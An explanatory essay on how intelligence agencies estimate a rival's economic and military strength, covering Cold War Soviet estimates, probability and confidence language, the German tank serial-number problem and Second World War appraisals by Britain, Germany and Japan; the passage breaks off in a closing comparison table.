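# How reliable are intelligence appraisals of an adversary's economic and military strength?

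## How an appraisal of a rival's strength is built and checked

An intelligence appraisal, or estimate, is a judgement of what a rival state can produce, deploy and endure. Analysts make it from incomplete evidence rather than by direct measurement. The rival's officials usually want to hide or inflate the true figures, and sometimes they don't know them either. Governments rely on these appraisals when they decide how much to spend on defence, which weapons to buy, whether an arms treaty is safe to sign and whether to go to war. Much of what we know about their accuracy comes from the Cold War. The United States and its allies spent four decades estimating the Soviet Union's strength from outside, and were later able to compare some of their estimates with the true figures.

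### Who makes the estimates, and from what

In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Intelligence Agency, the intelligence staffs of the armed services and a State Department bureau all appraise rivals' strength. On big questions they pool their views in a National Intelligence Estimate. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, follows the 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme from start to finish. Congress or a senior official asks for an estimate. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which runs the process, drafts the questions and circulates them to the agencies. An analyst drafts the text, representatives of each agency argue over it line by line (for Iran this took several rounds of several days each), and the agency heads approve it. The Iran text came to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes. Outside government, research institutes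 and academic economists make similar appraisals from open sources.

The raw material is mostly fragments, and each kind goes wrong in its own way.

- Official statistics cover the whole economy and are easy to get, but the rival controls them. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, retells an example from Andrew Marshall and Abram Shulsky, two former US defence officials. Soviet planners measured the output of glass factories by area, so the factories made the glass thinner. They met their quotas, and more of the glass broke.
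- Trade data are harder to doctor, since the partner country keeps its own record of each shipment. They miss smuggling and everything the rival both makes and uses at home.
- Intercepts pick up what units transmit. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on Soviet forces, mentions tunnels into Soviet military telephone lines in Vienna and Berlin, and radar stations in Turkey, Iran and Alaska that followed missile tests.
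- Agents, defectors and émigrés can report on plans and on mood, which no camera records. They are few, and they have motives of their own. For Soviet forces Garthoff rates espionage as useful but worth far less than the technical sources.
- Imagery from aircraft and satellites is good for counting large things that stand outdoors. It is poor evidence on whether the engine starts.
- Captured equipment lets engineers find out what one item can do, and they learn almost nothing from it about the people who would use it.

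Still, analysts should not dismiss everything a rival publishes. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would cut his armed forces by a third, from 3,624,000 men. The US estimate was then 4,325,000. According to Garthoff, the director of the CIA ordered a review, and the armed services came back with even higher figures. When CIA analysts asked them to justify those figures in detail, in many cases they couldn't. The new estimate accepted Khrushchev's number, about 700,000 lower than the earlier US figure, as "substantially correct".

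### Forces, industry and institutions

The basic product of an appraisal of military forces is the order of battle, a list of a rival's units with their size, equipment and location. An analyst first identifies units from radio traffic, vehicle markings, prisoners or photographs, and works out which larger formation each belongs to. Knowing the structure then helps the analyst fill gaps. A Soviet motorised rifle regiment, for instance, seldom operated without the rest of its division, so an analyst who found one regiment would provisionally assume the whole division was in the area. The analyst then estimates each unit's strength by taking the standard complement of men and weapons for its type and reducing it to what the unit probably has. The analyst also assesses readiness, which covers training, maintenance, fuel, ammunition and the time the unit needs before it can fight. U.S. Marine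 Corps doctrine still includes this old method as a step in evaluating an adversary.

Appraisals tend to go wrong when analysts estimate how far an army's units fall short of full strength. In the 1950s US analysts credited the Soviet army with about 175 divisions, a count that Garthoff considers probably sound. They also assumed that the divisions were, on average, at 70 percent of full strength. Closer study put the average at about half that, so the analysts had credited the divisions with roughly twice as many soldiers as they had. This was probably partly because analysts could closely watch the divisions in East Germany, which were among the better manned.

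To estimate industrial output, analysts locate the plants, work out what goes into them (steel, electricity, labour, machine tools, imported parts) and infer what comes out. The scarcest input limits output. If a tank plant can get engines for 80 tanks a month, gun barrels for 50 and sights for 120, it can build only 50, and a second shift on the assembly line adds nothing until more barrels are available. Capacity to expand is harder to estimate than present output because the bottleneck that matters in a long war may not have appeared yet. Mobilisation, the conversion of people and industry from civil to war use, depends on how many such bottlenecks there are and how fast the state can clear them. To compare whole defence budgets, analysts also have to convert physical items into money. Building-block costing does this by multiplying the number of each item by what it would cost to make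 or run, but the conversion introduces problems of its own.

Institutions are the hardest part of a rival's strength to appraise. Command, training, corruption and morale determine how much of the counted strength is available in a war, but nobody can count them because they have no natural unit. The best evidence about them appears during fighting, which is too late for an estimate. The rival's own leaders may be badly informed, because the officers who sell the fuel and invent the training hours also write the reports. A spy with access to those leaders would then pass on the same false information. These qualities can also change, so conscripts who flee in one war may hold their positions in another.

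Analysts can use proxies such as flying hours, the scale of exercises, desertions, unpaid wages and the stories of émigrés. Marshall and Shulsky wanted more of this material in estimates of the Soviet economy. The difficulty is partly professional. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* quotes the economist Anders Åslund on the choice specialists face between a conservative figure, which they can defend with the usual arguments but which is bound to be too high, and an attempt at a realistic one, which rests more on personal judgement. Critics can always dismiss the second figure as anecdote, so analysts keep returning to what they can count, whether or not it matters most.

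### One tank force, worked through

Suppose a rival has 900 to 1,100 tanks, factories that build 50 to 100 a month, and repair shops that keep 60 to 80 percent of the fleet serviceable. If it loses no tanks, the low estimate of its usable tanks in a year is (900 + 12 × 50) × 0.6 = 900, and the high estimate is (1,100 + 12 × 100) × 0.8 = 1,840. The crews might also be anywhere from half to fully effective. If a tank with a half-effective crew counts as half a tank, which is a crude assumption, the low estimate falls to 450 and the high estimate stays at 1,840.

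| Step | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks today | 900 | 1,100 | 1.2 |
| With a year's production | 1,500 | 2,300 | 1.5 |
| Serviceable | 900 | 1,840 | 2.0 |
| Allowing for crews | 450 | 1,840 | 4.1 |

Each input seems reasonable, and the starting count is accurate to within 10 percent, yet the high end of the final estimate is four times the low end. The starting count is the best-known number, but it contributes least to this spread. If a perfect satellite survey fixed the present fleet at exactly 1,000, the final range would be 480 to 1,760, hardly narrower than before. If the government instead knew exactly how good the crews were, the high end would be only about twice the low end. Unfortunately, a government can get more satellite photographs much more easily than it can find out how good the crews are.

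The extremes of the range require everything to go badly, or well, at once, and how likely that is depends on whether the unknowns are linked. If each varies evenly and independently across its range, the average is just under 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 230, so most outcomes fall between roughly 770 and 1,230. But the unknowns probably are linked. An army whose officers steal spare parts is likely to skimp on training too, so low serviceability and poor crews occur together. The stronger such links are, the more likely the extremes become.

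### From a count to a net assessment

A force ratio divides one side's figure by the other's. If the home side has 1,000 usable tanks and the rival has between 450 and 1,840, the ratio of rival to home tanks is between 0.45 and 1.84.

A net assessment goes further and compares how the two sides' forces would fare against each other in a given conflict. (Marshall was the founding director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.) The assessor estimates, for example, how many of a side's tanks could reach a particular river crossing in the first ten days, which railways they would use, whose aircraft would be overhead and how many anti-tank missiles they would face. These details matter because the side with the smaller army can have the larger force where the fighting happens. The assessor also has to be as suspicious of the home side's figures as of the rival's, including those for its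 crews and the serviceability of its equipment. This is awkward because the people who supply those figures are colleagues with budgets to protect.

The balance also depends on allies. Suppose a neighbouring state has 600 usable tanks and the rival has 1,000, near the middle of its estimated range. If the neighbour stays neutral, the two sides are level at 1,000 each. If it joins the home side, the ratio of rival to home tanks drops to about 0.63, and if it joins the rival, the ratio rises to 1.6. With the neighbour on the rival's side, even the lowest estimate of 450 tanks becomes 1,050 and puts the rival slightly ahead. A better count of the rival's tanks would not show which side the neighbour will join. The neighbour's government may not decide until the crisis comes, in which case there is no decision for spies to discover when the estimate is made.

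### Capability and intention

What a neighbour chooses to do depends on its leaders' intentions. A tank count measures its capabilities, or what it could do if they chose. Capabilities take years to build and leave traces, but a few people can change an intention in an afternoon. According to the scope note in the 2007 Iran estimate, whose main findings Treverton reprints, a ten-year horizon suited capabilities better than intentions.

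The reception of that estimate also shows how easily readers confuse the two. Its opening judgement was that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and many readers took this as a finding about what Iran was able to do. But a footnote limited "programme" to weapon design and covert work on uranium, and excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civil. The supply of enriched uranium set the pace at which Iran could get a bomb, and the estimators had not changed their timeline for that supply.

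Early Cold War estimators often described what an adversary could do without assessing what it intended to do. Garthoff describes a series of US estimates, from 1946 to 1952, of what Soviet forces could do if they attacked, usually a year and a half to two years ahead. As the years passed, the estimates moved the date of the possible attack later. In April 1950, however, CIA analysts wrote that even a stock of 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviet leaders to attack. Military intelligence and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and within two months the CIA had dropped the point.

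Much of this came from worst-case estimating, the practice of reporting the most dangerous plausible strength instead of the most likely one. The reasoning was that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only waste some money. This is a poor rule for estimating how many tanks a rival has, because a policymaker who can't see the padding will add his own safety margin. It may be defensible for deciding how many tanks to buy. Garthoff's deeper objection is that the estimators treated Soviet strength as independent of American programmes, when Soviet programmes were partly a reaction to them. An inflated estimate can prompt a build-up at home, and the rival's response can then make the estimate look accurate.

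Mirror-imaging, a different mistake, is assuming that a rival reasons, organises or fights as one's own side does. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross between continents and supposed that Soviet planners did too. So in 1954 they expected the Soviet air force to have 850 refuelling tankers by 1959 to extend the range of its bombers. It acquired about 70. In 1960 they estimated that the Soviet Union would need 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not America. The force eventually reached 709. The NATO bases near Soviet borders were important to Moscow. The same wrong idea about Soviet priorities thus led planners to overestimate one weapon and underestimate another, whereas simple pessimism would have led them to overestimate both.

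### Probability words and confidence levels

Readers of an estimate need to know how likely an event is and, separately, how good the evidence is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for both in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). For likelihood, the directive gives analysts two parallel sets of terms and ties each term to a range of probabilities.

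| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale leaves out 0 and 100 percent, and its bands differ in width. "Likely" covers 25 percentage points and "roughly even chance" covers ten. This still leaves room for argument, but less than before. The style manual for US signals intelligence once suggested "possible" for 20 percent and "probable" for 80. *Write Right* (2005), a note in SIDtoday, an internal National Security Agency newsletter, reports that writers could by then use any terms they were comfortable with and could defend. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief considers the present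 scale prone to misunderstanding and proposes a simpler one.

A confidence level is the analysts' stated view of how good the basis for a judgement is. ODNI links it to the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analysts' grasp of the topic, and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. What the directive lacks is any definition of high, moderate and low. For those one has to go to the National Intelligence Council's own explanation, which Treverton reprints from the Iran estimate:

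- High confidence generally means that the judgement rests on high-quality information, or that the nature of the question allows a solid answer. It can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence generally means credible and plausible information without enough quality or corroboration to justify more.
- Low confidence generally means questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated information, or serious doubts about the sources.

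For the tank force, this might read: "The rival will probably have more than 800 usable tanks in a year. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we know little about the crews." The Iran estimate, written before the ban on mixing likelihood and confidence in one sentence, assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material. This meant that the analysts thought the import more likely than not but distrusted their evidence. The agencies had high confidence that the activities they knew about had stopped for several years, but they disagreed about how confident to be that the entire programme had halted. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that it had.

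Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, doubt that the distinction between likelihood and confidence is coherent. In a paper that ODNI released in 2024 (the research stops in April 2019), they point out that the same factors affect both measures. Their example is an analyst who writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this judgment is low. This makes no sense, because evidence that weak could not justify "almost certainly". The researchers also found that most agencies used the same three confidence levels but set different criteria for them. All put the quality of sources first, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts appeared to default to "moderate" for most products.

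The criticism of the practice looks right, but the idea seems worth keeping. Suppose two analysts each put the chance that a rival has over 1,000 tanks at 60 percent, one after years of satellite counts and the other on the word of a single defector. A new photograph next week should barely change the first analyst's estimate but may completely change the second's. A policymaker who can wait a week would want to know what evidence the estimate rests on.

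### Bias, wide error and poor calibration

Appraisals can be unreliable because of bias or scatter, which call for different remedies. Bias is error that leans the same way each time. If the rival has 1,000 tanks and successive estimates are 1,250, 1,300 and 1,350, the bias is 300 too many. Scatter is how widely the estimates vary. Estimates of 700, 1,000 and 1,300 have no bias because they average 1,000, but a single estimate can still be off by 300. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the estimates. Averaging many independent estimates reduces the scatter but not the bias.

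The 2002 pre-war estimate of Iraq's weapons is the standard example of bias. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* summarises the 2004 Senate inquiry, which concluded that the analysts had relied more on an assumption that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction than on an objective evaluation of their information. When analysts all share an assumption, they interpret each ambiguous report to fit it, so collecting more reports doesn't cancel the error.

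US estimates of Soviet military manpower in the 1950s failed in a less familiar way. According to Garthoff, actual manpower rose from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then fell to around 4 million by the late 1950s. US estimates stayed between 4 and 4.5 million through the early and middle 1950s. They were far too low at the peak and too high by the time Khrushchev spoke. These errors partly offset each other over the whole period, but that would not have helped anyone planning for 1952.

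Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of a hundred judgements that an analyst labels "likely", between 55 and 80 should come true. If only 40 do, the analyst is overconfident, however good the reasoning looked in each case. The teaching text *Looking at the Fine Print* describes how, past a certain point, new information raises analysts' confidence while their chance of being right stays about the same. This finding is familiar from the work of Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote on the psychology of analysis. A well-calibrated estimate can still be of little use. The range of 450 to 1,840 tanks, for example, may be well calibrated but too wide to help a general decide what to do.

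### What a check can show

The easiest check is to review the reasoning. ODNI requires each agency to evaluate its products against the analytic standards, and a reviewer can check whether the text describes its sources, states its assumptions and considers alternatives. An estimate can do all three and still be wrong. Outside experts can examine the methods more closely. In 1972 US intelligence set up a Military-Economic Advisory Panel on Soviet defence spending. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* recounts that its members were to have full access to the information and methods in use. Such a panel can catch a bad method, but it can't supply missing data such as the Soviet ledgers that the CIA didn't have.

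Comparing different agencies' estimates from the same date gives a rough idea of how large the error might be. If two agencies differ by a factor of two, at least one of them is badly wrong. Agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because the agencies may share a source or an assumption. The only real test of calibration is scored forecasting, in which people assign probabilities to events and someone later records what happened. This requires many questions with clear answers, and a question like "Is the rival's army well led?" is too vague to score.

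Other checks compare the estimate with evidence of the rival's actual strength. Satellite photographs and, decades later, declassified files can establish how many missiles or bombers existed, so they are good at exposing bias in counts of large objects. After a regime falls, economists can recalculate its national accounts to test an estimate of the whole economy, but the old records may be false and there is no single correct way to price a tank that was never sold on a market. Combat is the only check that tests institutions, but it is a single trial whose outcome depends on training, terrain, allies, luck and the quality of the plan, so a defeat doesn't reveal which part of the appraisal was wrong.

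Captured records are the best check on an estimate. When one side wins completely and seizes the other's factory ledgers and unit returns, historians can compare the estimate for a particular month with the figure the rival's own officials were using. That is how they could test serial-number estimation, which infers total production from the numbers on captured equipment. But few states are defeated so completely that their records are captured. The records also cover only what clerks wrote down, such as tanks built and men on the roll, which seldom includes how hard those men would fight.

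## Wartime estimates checked against captured records

Germany's defeat in 1945 was so complete that Allied teams could take over the files of Albert Speer's armaments ministry. Analysts who had spent years estimating German output could then look up the official figures. Evidence on two other big wartime appraisals took longer to emerge. Soviet archives opened decades later, and two of the Japanese reports turned up in a late professor's papers and on a second-hand book site.

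### German tanks

Allied estimates of German arms output were poor in the first years of the war. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe the two methods then in use. Analysts either projected prewar production forward from British or American experience, or took the German order of battle and multiplied the number of units by the equipment each should have had. Agents and prisoners gave such contradictory reports about individual factories that analysts could find support for any figure, and they usually chose one that seemed reasonable.

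In early 1943 a group at the American embassy in London began estimating German production from the markings on captured equipment. It started with tyres because British experts had already copied the markings from about 2,000 of them, found on crashed aircraft and in supply dumps in North Africa. Each tyre bore its maker's name, a serial number and a two-letter date code. The makers had meant the codes only to hide a tyre's age from customers, and some were easy to break. Fulda used the letters of FULDA MUNSTER for the twelve months, and Dunlop used "Dunlop Arbeit" spelt backwards. From the serial numbers and dates, the group estimated output at 175,500 tyres a month for early 1943. Speer's files later showed a monthly average of 186,100 for the year. Other Allied methods had produced estimates between 900,000 and 1.2 million.

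Tank production was harder to estimate because German officials allotted blocks of a hundred chassis numbers to each model and often left the end of a block unused. The analysts noticed this from the last two digits of the chassis numbers they had collected. For the Mark I tank, 37 percent fell in the first quarter of a block and 18 percent in the last, whereas full blocks would give about 25 percent in each. They used this pattern to estimate how much of each block was unused. Their sample of about 1,200 chassis numbers came mostly from captured log books, repair records and unit lists. The embassy group estimated that Germany had built no more than 14,000 tanks in all, at a time when Allied intelligence believed the total was some 40,000.

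### The German tank problem

Statisticians have since turned the method's central step into a textbook exercise. In it, a factory numbers its tanks from 1 to N, and the enemy captures k of them at random. The highest captured serial number is m. N can't be smaller than m and is probably larger, since capturing the newest tank would take luck.

To estimate how much larger, look at the numbers missing below m. There are m − k of them, and they lie in k gaps, one below each captured serial. The average gap is therefore (m − k)/k, which equals m/k − 1. If the captures are random, the gap above m should on average be as long as the others, so the estimate adds one more average gap to m:

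N = m + (m/k − 1) = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

For the serials 19, 40, 42 and 60, the gaps contain 18, 20, 1 and 17 missing numbers. The average is 14, and adding it to the highest serial, 60, gives an estimate of 74. The formula gives the same answer, 60 × 1.25 − 1 = 74.

A more formal derivation starts from the probability that the highest of k serials is exactly m. The other k − 1 serials must come from the m − 1 lower numbers, so the probability is C(m − 1, k − 1)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging m over these probabilities gives an expected highest serial of k(N + 1)/(k + 1). Setting this equal to the observed m and solving for N gives the same formula, which is therefore unbiased.

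An unbiased estimate from four tanks can still be far from the true number. If the factory has built 74 tanks, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 15. A factory that had built 125 would still produce a highest serial of 60 or less about one time in twenty. But the standard deviation is roughly the number built divided by the number of serials in the sample, so doubling the sample halves it, whereas an ordinary average would need four times the sample. With 20 serials from a long production run, the 95 percent upper limit on the number built is only about 16 percent above the highest serial seen.

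Ruggles and Brodie don't print this formula, but they come close to it in their account of the Panther tank, which the Allies had barely encountered before the Normandy landings. Analysts had two specimens, and the makers of the rubber tyres on their wheels had numbered the moulds. On one tank, the highest mould number from one maker was 77 and the average gap was about 3, so the analysts estimated that this maker had about 80 moulds. British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could produce. After allowing for spares, the analysts estimated production at 270 Panthers a month for February 1944, compared with the German figure of 276.

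For all types of tank together, the comparison runs as follows.

| Month | Allied intelligence, August 1942 | Serial-number estimate | German record |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The conventional estimates are about four and a half to eight times actual production. The serial-number estimates are far better, but less accurate than their reputation suggests. In a popular account, the statisticians estimated output at 246 tanks a month and the actual figure was 245. Those are the averages of the three rows above, in which an overestimate of 47 in the first month largely cancels underestimates of 27 and 15 in the others. The estimate for June 1940 was 39 percent too high. Comparing the two methods is also somewhat unfair to the conventional analysts, who were writing in August 1942. The embassy group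 started work in 1943 and had documents that had not been captured when the earlier estimates were made.

### When serial numbers mislead

The formula depends on unbroken numbering from a known starting point and on the captured items being a representative sample of the factory's output. The embassy group made its worst errors where one of these conditions failed.

The group's estimates of assault guns (guns mounted on tank chassis) were 71 percent too low for 1942 and 62 percent too low for 1943. Field teams preferred to collect markings from tanks and brought back none for many types of assault gun. The group also did not adopt the figures from its own work on gun production, which indicated the right level. Its first report on the V-2 rocket missed about 1,230 of the 1,900 built, because the Germans had numbered the early test rockets in a separate series and fired none of them at England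 or Belgium.

The estimate of V-1 flying bomb production had a deeper flaw, because it treated parts as finished bombs. The assembly numbers were too complicated to use, so the analysts counted components and put output for June and July 1944 at 18,000. The serial numbers were an accurate guide to the parts, but the factories probably finished no more than 6,000 bombs, since they had run short of sheet metal for the bodies while other parts kept arriving.

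A government that knows about the method can easily defeat it by assigning serial numbers at random from a long list. Even a perfect count gives only the number of tanks the rival has built, so appraisals of whole countries went wrong in other ways.

### Britain and the German war economy

In 1939 officials at Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare, which ran the blockade, believed that rearmament had already stretched the German economy close to its limit and that shortages of oil, metals and food would soon start to reduce arms output. Output instead grew for almost five more years. German factories built 8,295 aircraft in 1939 and 39,807 in 1944. The real increase in aircraft production was somewhat smaller, because by 1944 the factories were concentrating on small fighters. But the index of all armaments kept by Speer's statisticians also rose, from 100 in early 1942 to 322 in July 1944,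 despite the bombing.

The belief that Germany was fully mobilised may also help explain the tank figures. An analyst who mistakenly thinks a large industrial country is already producing all it can will overestimate its current output and underestimate its future growth. Ruggles and Brodie gave a different but compatible explanation, blaming the myth of German invincibility that Nazi propagandists had built on the victories in Poland and France.

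The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large team that the American government sent to measure the effects of the air war, offered the first thorough account of the rise. Its economists interviewed Speer and worked through his ministry's statistics. They argued in *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on the German War Economy* (1945) that Hitler had planned for short wars and had spared civilians the sacrifices of a long one. By their account, consumption stayed high, most arms factories worked a single shift and the regime made little effort to bring more women into industry. This left a great deal of slack, which Speer began to take up after Germany failed to defeat the Soviet Union in 1941. If that is right, the British were mistaken about how hard the German economy was working.

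Richard Overy, a British historian, challenged this in a 1982 article, *Hitler's War and the German Economy*. He argued that Hitler had been preparing for a long, large war in the mid-1940s, and that the programme was only half finished when war began in 1939. By his figures, the share of industrial workers on military orders rose from about a fifth in 1939 to more than half in 1941. Consumption per head fell. Women already made up about 37 percent of the German workforce in 1939, against some 26 percent in Britain, so there were fewer left to recruit. In Overy's account, Germany was already putting great effort into war production in the early years but was inefficient, because the armed services kept changing designs and firms made too many models in small batches by craft methods.

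Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), also rejected the idea of an easy-going war economy, but he gave Speer less credit. Germany had been short of foreign exchange, steel and labour since the 1930s. The surge in output after 1942 drew on factories that the regime had begun to build before Speer took over, larger allocations of steel for ammunition, and millions of foreign workers, many of them forced. Output was also weak in early 1942, so Speer's record looks better than it should on an index that starts then.

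Overy's and Tooze's accounts fit the employment and consumption figures better than the Survey's does. By their accounts, the British were roughly right about the share of its resources that Germany was using, but wrong to assume that this share limited how much it could produce. If a country puts 20 percent more labour and material into arms and gets two and a half times as much from each unit, output triples, but an observer who counts only the inputs sees a 20 percent rise.

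The blockade planners had also assumed that Germany's territory and access to supplies would stay the same. The German pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939 opened a supply of oil and grain by land, and the conquests of 1940 added the industry and labour of France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Resources that were outside Germany when the estimate was made therefore helped sustain its economy.

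### Germany and the Soviet Union

On 11 August 1941, seven weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, Franz Halder, the chief of the German army's general staff, wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had now counted 360. He thought the divisions were badly armed and often badly led, but wrote that whenever the Germans destroyed a dozen, the Russians replaced them.

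Most of the error in the German estimates concerned Soviet reserves. German intelligence had a fair idea of the forces near the frontier but a very poor idea of how fast the Soviet state could replace them. Years of conscription had given the Soviet Union a pool of perhaps 14 million men with some military training. According to the American historian David Glantz, the Red Army created 194 new divisions between the invasion and December 1941, and brought another 97 to the front from elsewhere in the country.

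Halder's two figures somewhat exaggerate the mistake. Some of the 360 divisions had ceased to exist by the time he wrote, and others were far below strength. The Soviet command had also cut the official size of a rifle division in the summer of 1941, from about 14,500 men to under 11,000. American analysts had the same trouble with under-strength Soviet divisions in the 1950s. To estimate how long the fighting would last, German planners still needed to know the size of the Soviet Union's trained reserves, which they could not learn from the order of battle.

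German planners made a similar mistake about industry. They expected the loss of Leningrad, Moscow and the Ukraine to cripple Soviet arms production. By the official Soviet count, managers and railwaymen moved about 1,500 large factories out of the path of the invasion between July and November 1941, many of them to the Urals and beyond. Because so many plants moved, even a complete list of their original locations would have helped an appraiser little. Production dropped badly that autumn, then recovered. On the index in the official Soviet history, munitions output rose from 100 in 1940 to 186 in 1942 and 251 in 1944. In 1942 Soviet factories built 25,436 aircraft and German factories built 15,596.

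Britain and the United States eventually sent the Soviet Union several hundred thousand trucks, along with food, aluminium and aircraft, which greatly increased how far and how fast the Red Army could advance. But most of the American deliveries came from 1943 onwards, so they explain hardly any of the shortfall that Halder recorded in August 1941. It would therefore be wrong to excuse the German estimate on the ground that nobody could have foreseen American help.

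Germany had little intelligence on the Soviet Union because it had few agents there and limited air reconnaissance of the interior. The Red Army's poor performance against Finland in 1939–40 and Stalin's killing of much of its officer corps were real grounds for a low opinion of it. Where evidence was missing, the Germans relied on assumptions rooted in Nazi racial contempt, and few officers had any reason to argue for a higher figure.

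### Japan and the United States

The Japanese case is harder to explain as an intelligence failure, because the army's own experts told it that the United States was far stronger. In September 1939, after Soviet forces defeated the army at Nomonhan on the Mongolian border, a colonel in the Army Ministry asked an accounting officer, Lieutenant Colonel Akimaru Jirō, to set up a unit to study economic warfare. Akimaru recruited leading economists of several schools, including the Marxist Arisawa Hiromi, who was on bail for a political offence.

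In *Conclusions of the Economic Research by the Army's Akimaru Unit*, Makino Kuniaki, a historian of economic thought, describes how the unit's group studying Japan reported around the end of 1940 that the country could not fight a war twice the size of its existing war in China. The army's war-preparations section made its own calculations, probably in contact with the unit. In March 1941 it estimated that Japan's material strength would fall to 75–80 percent of its starting level in the first year of a war with Britain and the United States and to 65–70 percent in the second. It judged a war of under two years feasible if the Soviet Union stayed out, and a longer one very dangerous.

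Makino's *Survey of Combined Anglo-American Economic Strength: A Report of the Army's Akimaru Unit* examines the findings on Britain and the United States that the unit's economists presented in July 1941. They concluded that Britain had too little labour to sustain a war on its own with four million men under arms. The United States, they estimated, could equip its own forces using only about 60 percent of the labour it could mobilise. After 12 to 18 months, it could cover the whole British deficit and still have $7–8 billion of war material a year to give to others.

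The economists did find one weak point, in that American supplies had to cross the Atlantic. They calculated that sinking 500,000 tons of British shipping a month would make American aid useless, because they estimated that British and American yards together could not build much more than 6 million tons in 1943, or 500,000 a month. The 6 million was the sum of the two countries' best years after the First World War, 4.08 million tons in the United States and 2.06 million in Britain. American yards had since learned to weld hulls and assemble ships from prefabricated sections, and in 1943 they alone built 12.5 million tons of merchant ships. The true threshold was therefore above a million tons a month, and Makino remarks that the survey was wrong on its most important point. In 1942 the Axis sank more than 600,000 tons of Allied and neutral shipping a month, which by the economists' arithmetic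 should have brought Britain close to collapse.

A companion report on Germany also had a mixed record. Its writer, Takemura Tadao, argued that German industry had reached full employment by 1937–38, that the armed forces were relying on stockpiles and that their economic strength would decline from 1942. Like the British in 1939, he was wrong about the direction of German arms output. But he judged Germany's prospects better than most officers in Berlin did that month. He wrote that Germany could not sustain a long war against Britain and the United States without Soviet labour and grain, and that the outcome of the whole war therefore depended on whether the Soviet campaign ended in about two months, as the German army expected.

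That summer the Total War Research Institute, a government college, had about 35 young officials and officers act as a cabinet and simulate a war with the United States. According to Inose Naoki's history of the exercise, they concluded that Japan would do well at first, lose a long war and finally face a Soviet attack. Tōjō Hideki, the army minister, heard their report in August and told them that real wars do not go according to plan, and that nobody had expected Japan to beat Russia in 1904 either.

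### Why Japan's leaders went to war anyway

Arisawa said after the war that the army had burned the unit's report because the findings were so unwelcome. Makino shows that this is almost certainly false. Copies survive, including one he bought through an online book database, and the unit's publications of 1942 refer to the reports as already distributed. The army had no reason to burn them, because the economists had described American strength accurately but then recommended attacks on British shipping and colonies, subversion in the United States and an advance into South-East Asia. Makino calls the suggestions about America little more than an essay exercise. He thinks the reports could support almost any reading, as might be expected from scholars who depended on the army's patronage. The survey's recommendations were quite similar to the plan for ending the war that Japan's leaders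 approved on 15 November 1941, which aimed to defeat Britain first and so bring the Americans to negotiate.

The leaders also heard bad news from the navy. In *The Conflict of Realism and Liberalism* (2014), Saitō quotes a navy official's note on an audience with the emperor at the end of July 1941. Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, had presented a paper that promised victory. When the emperor asked about a long war, Nagano admitted that he could not see how the sums would work out.

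In a 2018 book on the unit, Makino explains the decision with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological model of choice under risk, in which people tend to gamble when every option looks like a loss. In one of the 1979 experiments, subjects chose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble's expected loss was larger, at 3,200, yet 92 percent took it. By the autumn of 1941, an American oil embargo had given Japan's leaders roughly this kind of choice. If they stayed at peace and made no concessions, fuel would run out in two or three years and the country would be helpless. War would very probably end in something worse, but there was a small chance that Germany would win in Europe and the Americans would lose the will to fight. A more accurate estimate of American steel output does not change the form of that choice, and it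 may even have strengthened the case for fighting early.

Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, applies the same theory to the army, particularly to how emotion and desire shaped its view of the options. Other historians put more weight on how the government worked. Tsuneki (2019), introducing a journal issue on *Risk Choice and Democracy*, credits Makino with the further point that divided command made the riskier course more attractive, and thinks the same could happen in a democracy. Kingston, reviewing Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* in *A High-Stakes Gamble*, reports Hotta's view that nobody in the decision-making system felt responsible for starting the war.

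*The Pacific War*, a chapter of a Japanese study of preventive war, explains the attack without psychology. It argues that Japan's leaders saw their country's power declining as the American navy grew and the oil ran down, and preferred to fight while a short war still seemed winnable. Whether this explanation or prospect theory fits better depends on how likely the leaders thought success was. If they thought they had a fair chance, the decision was a bad bet based on a bad estimate. If they put the chance at a few percent, something like prospect theory, or divided responsibility, is needed to explain why they went ahead. The admissions by Nagano and others suggest that the leaders were pessimistic, which favours the second reading.

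### Resilience, mobilisation and alliances

The three national appraisals went wrong in comparable places.

| Appraisal | Resilience | Mobilisation | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain on Germany, 1939 | Expected shortages to bite early | Took heavy use of resources for a limit on output | Assumed a blockade that Soviet trade and German conquests then weakened |
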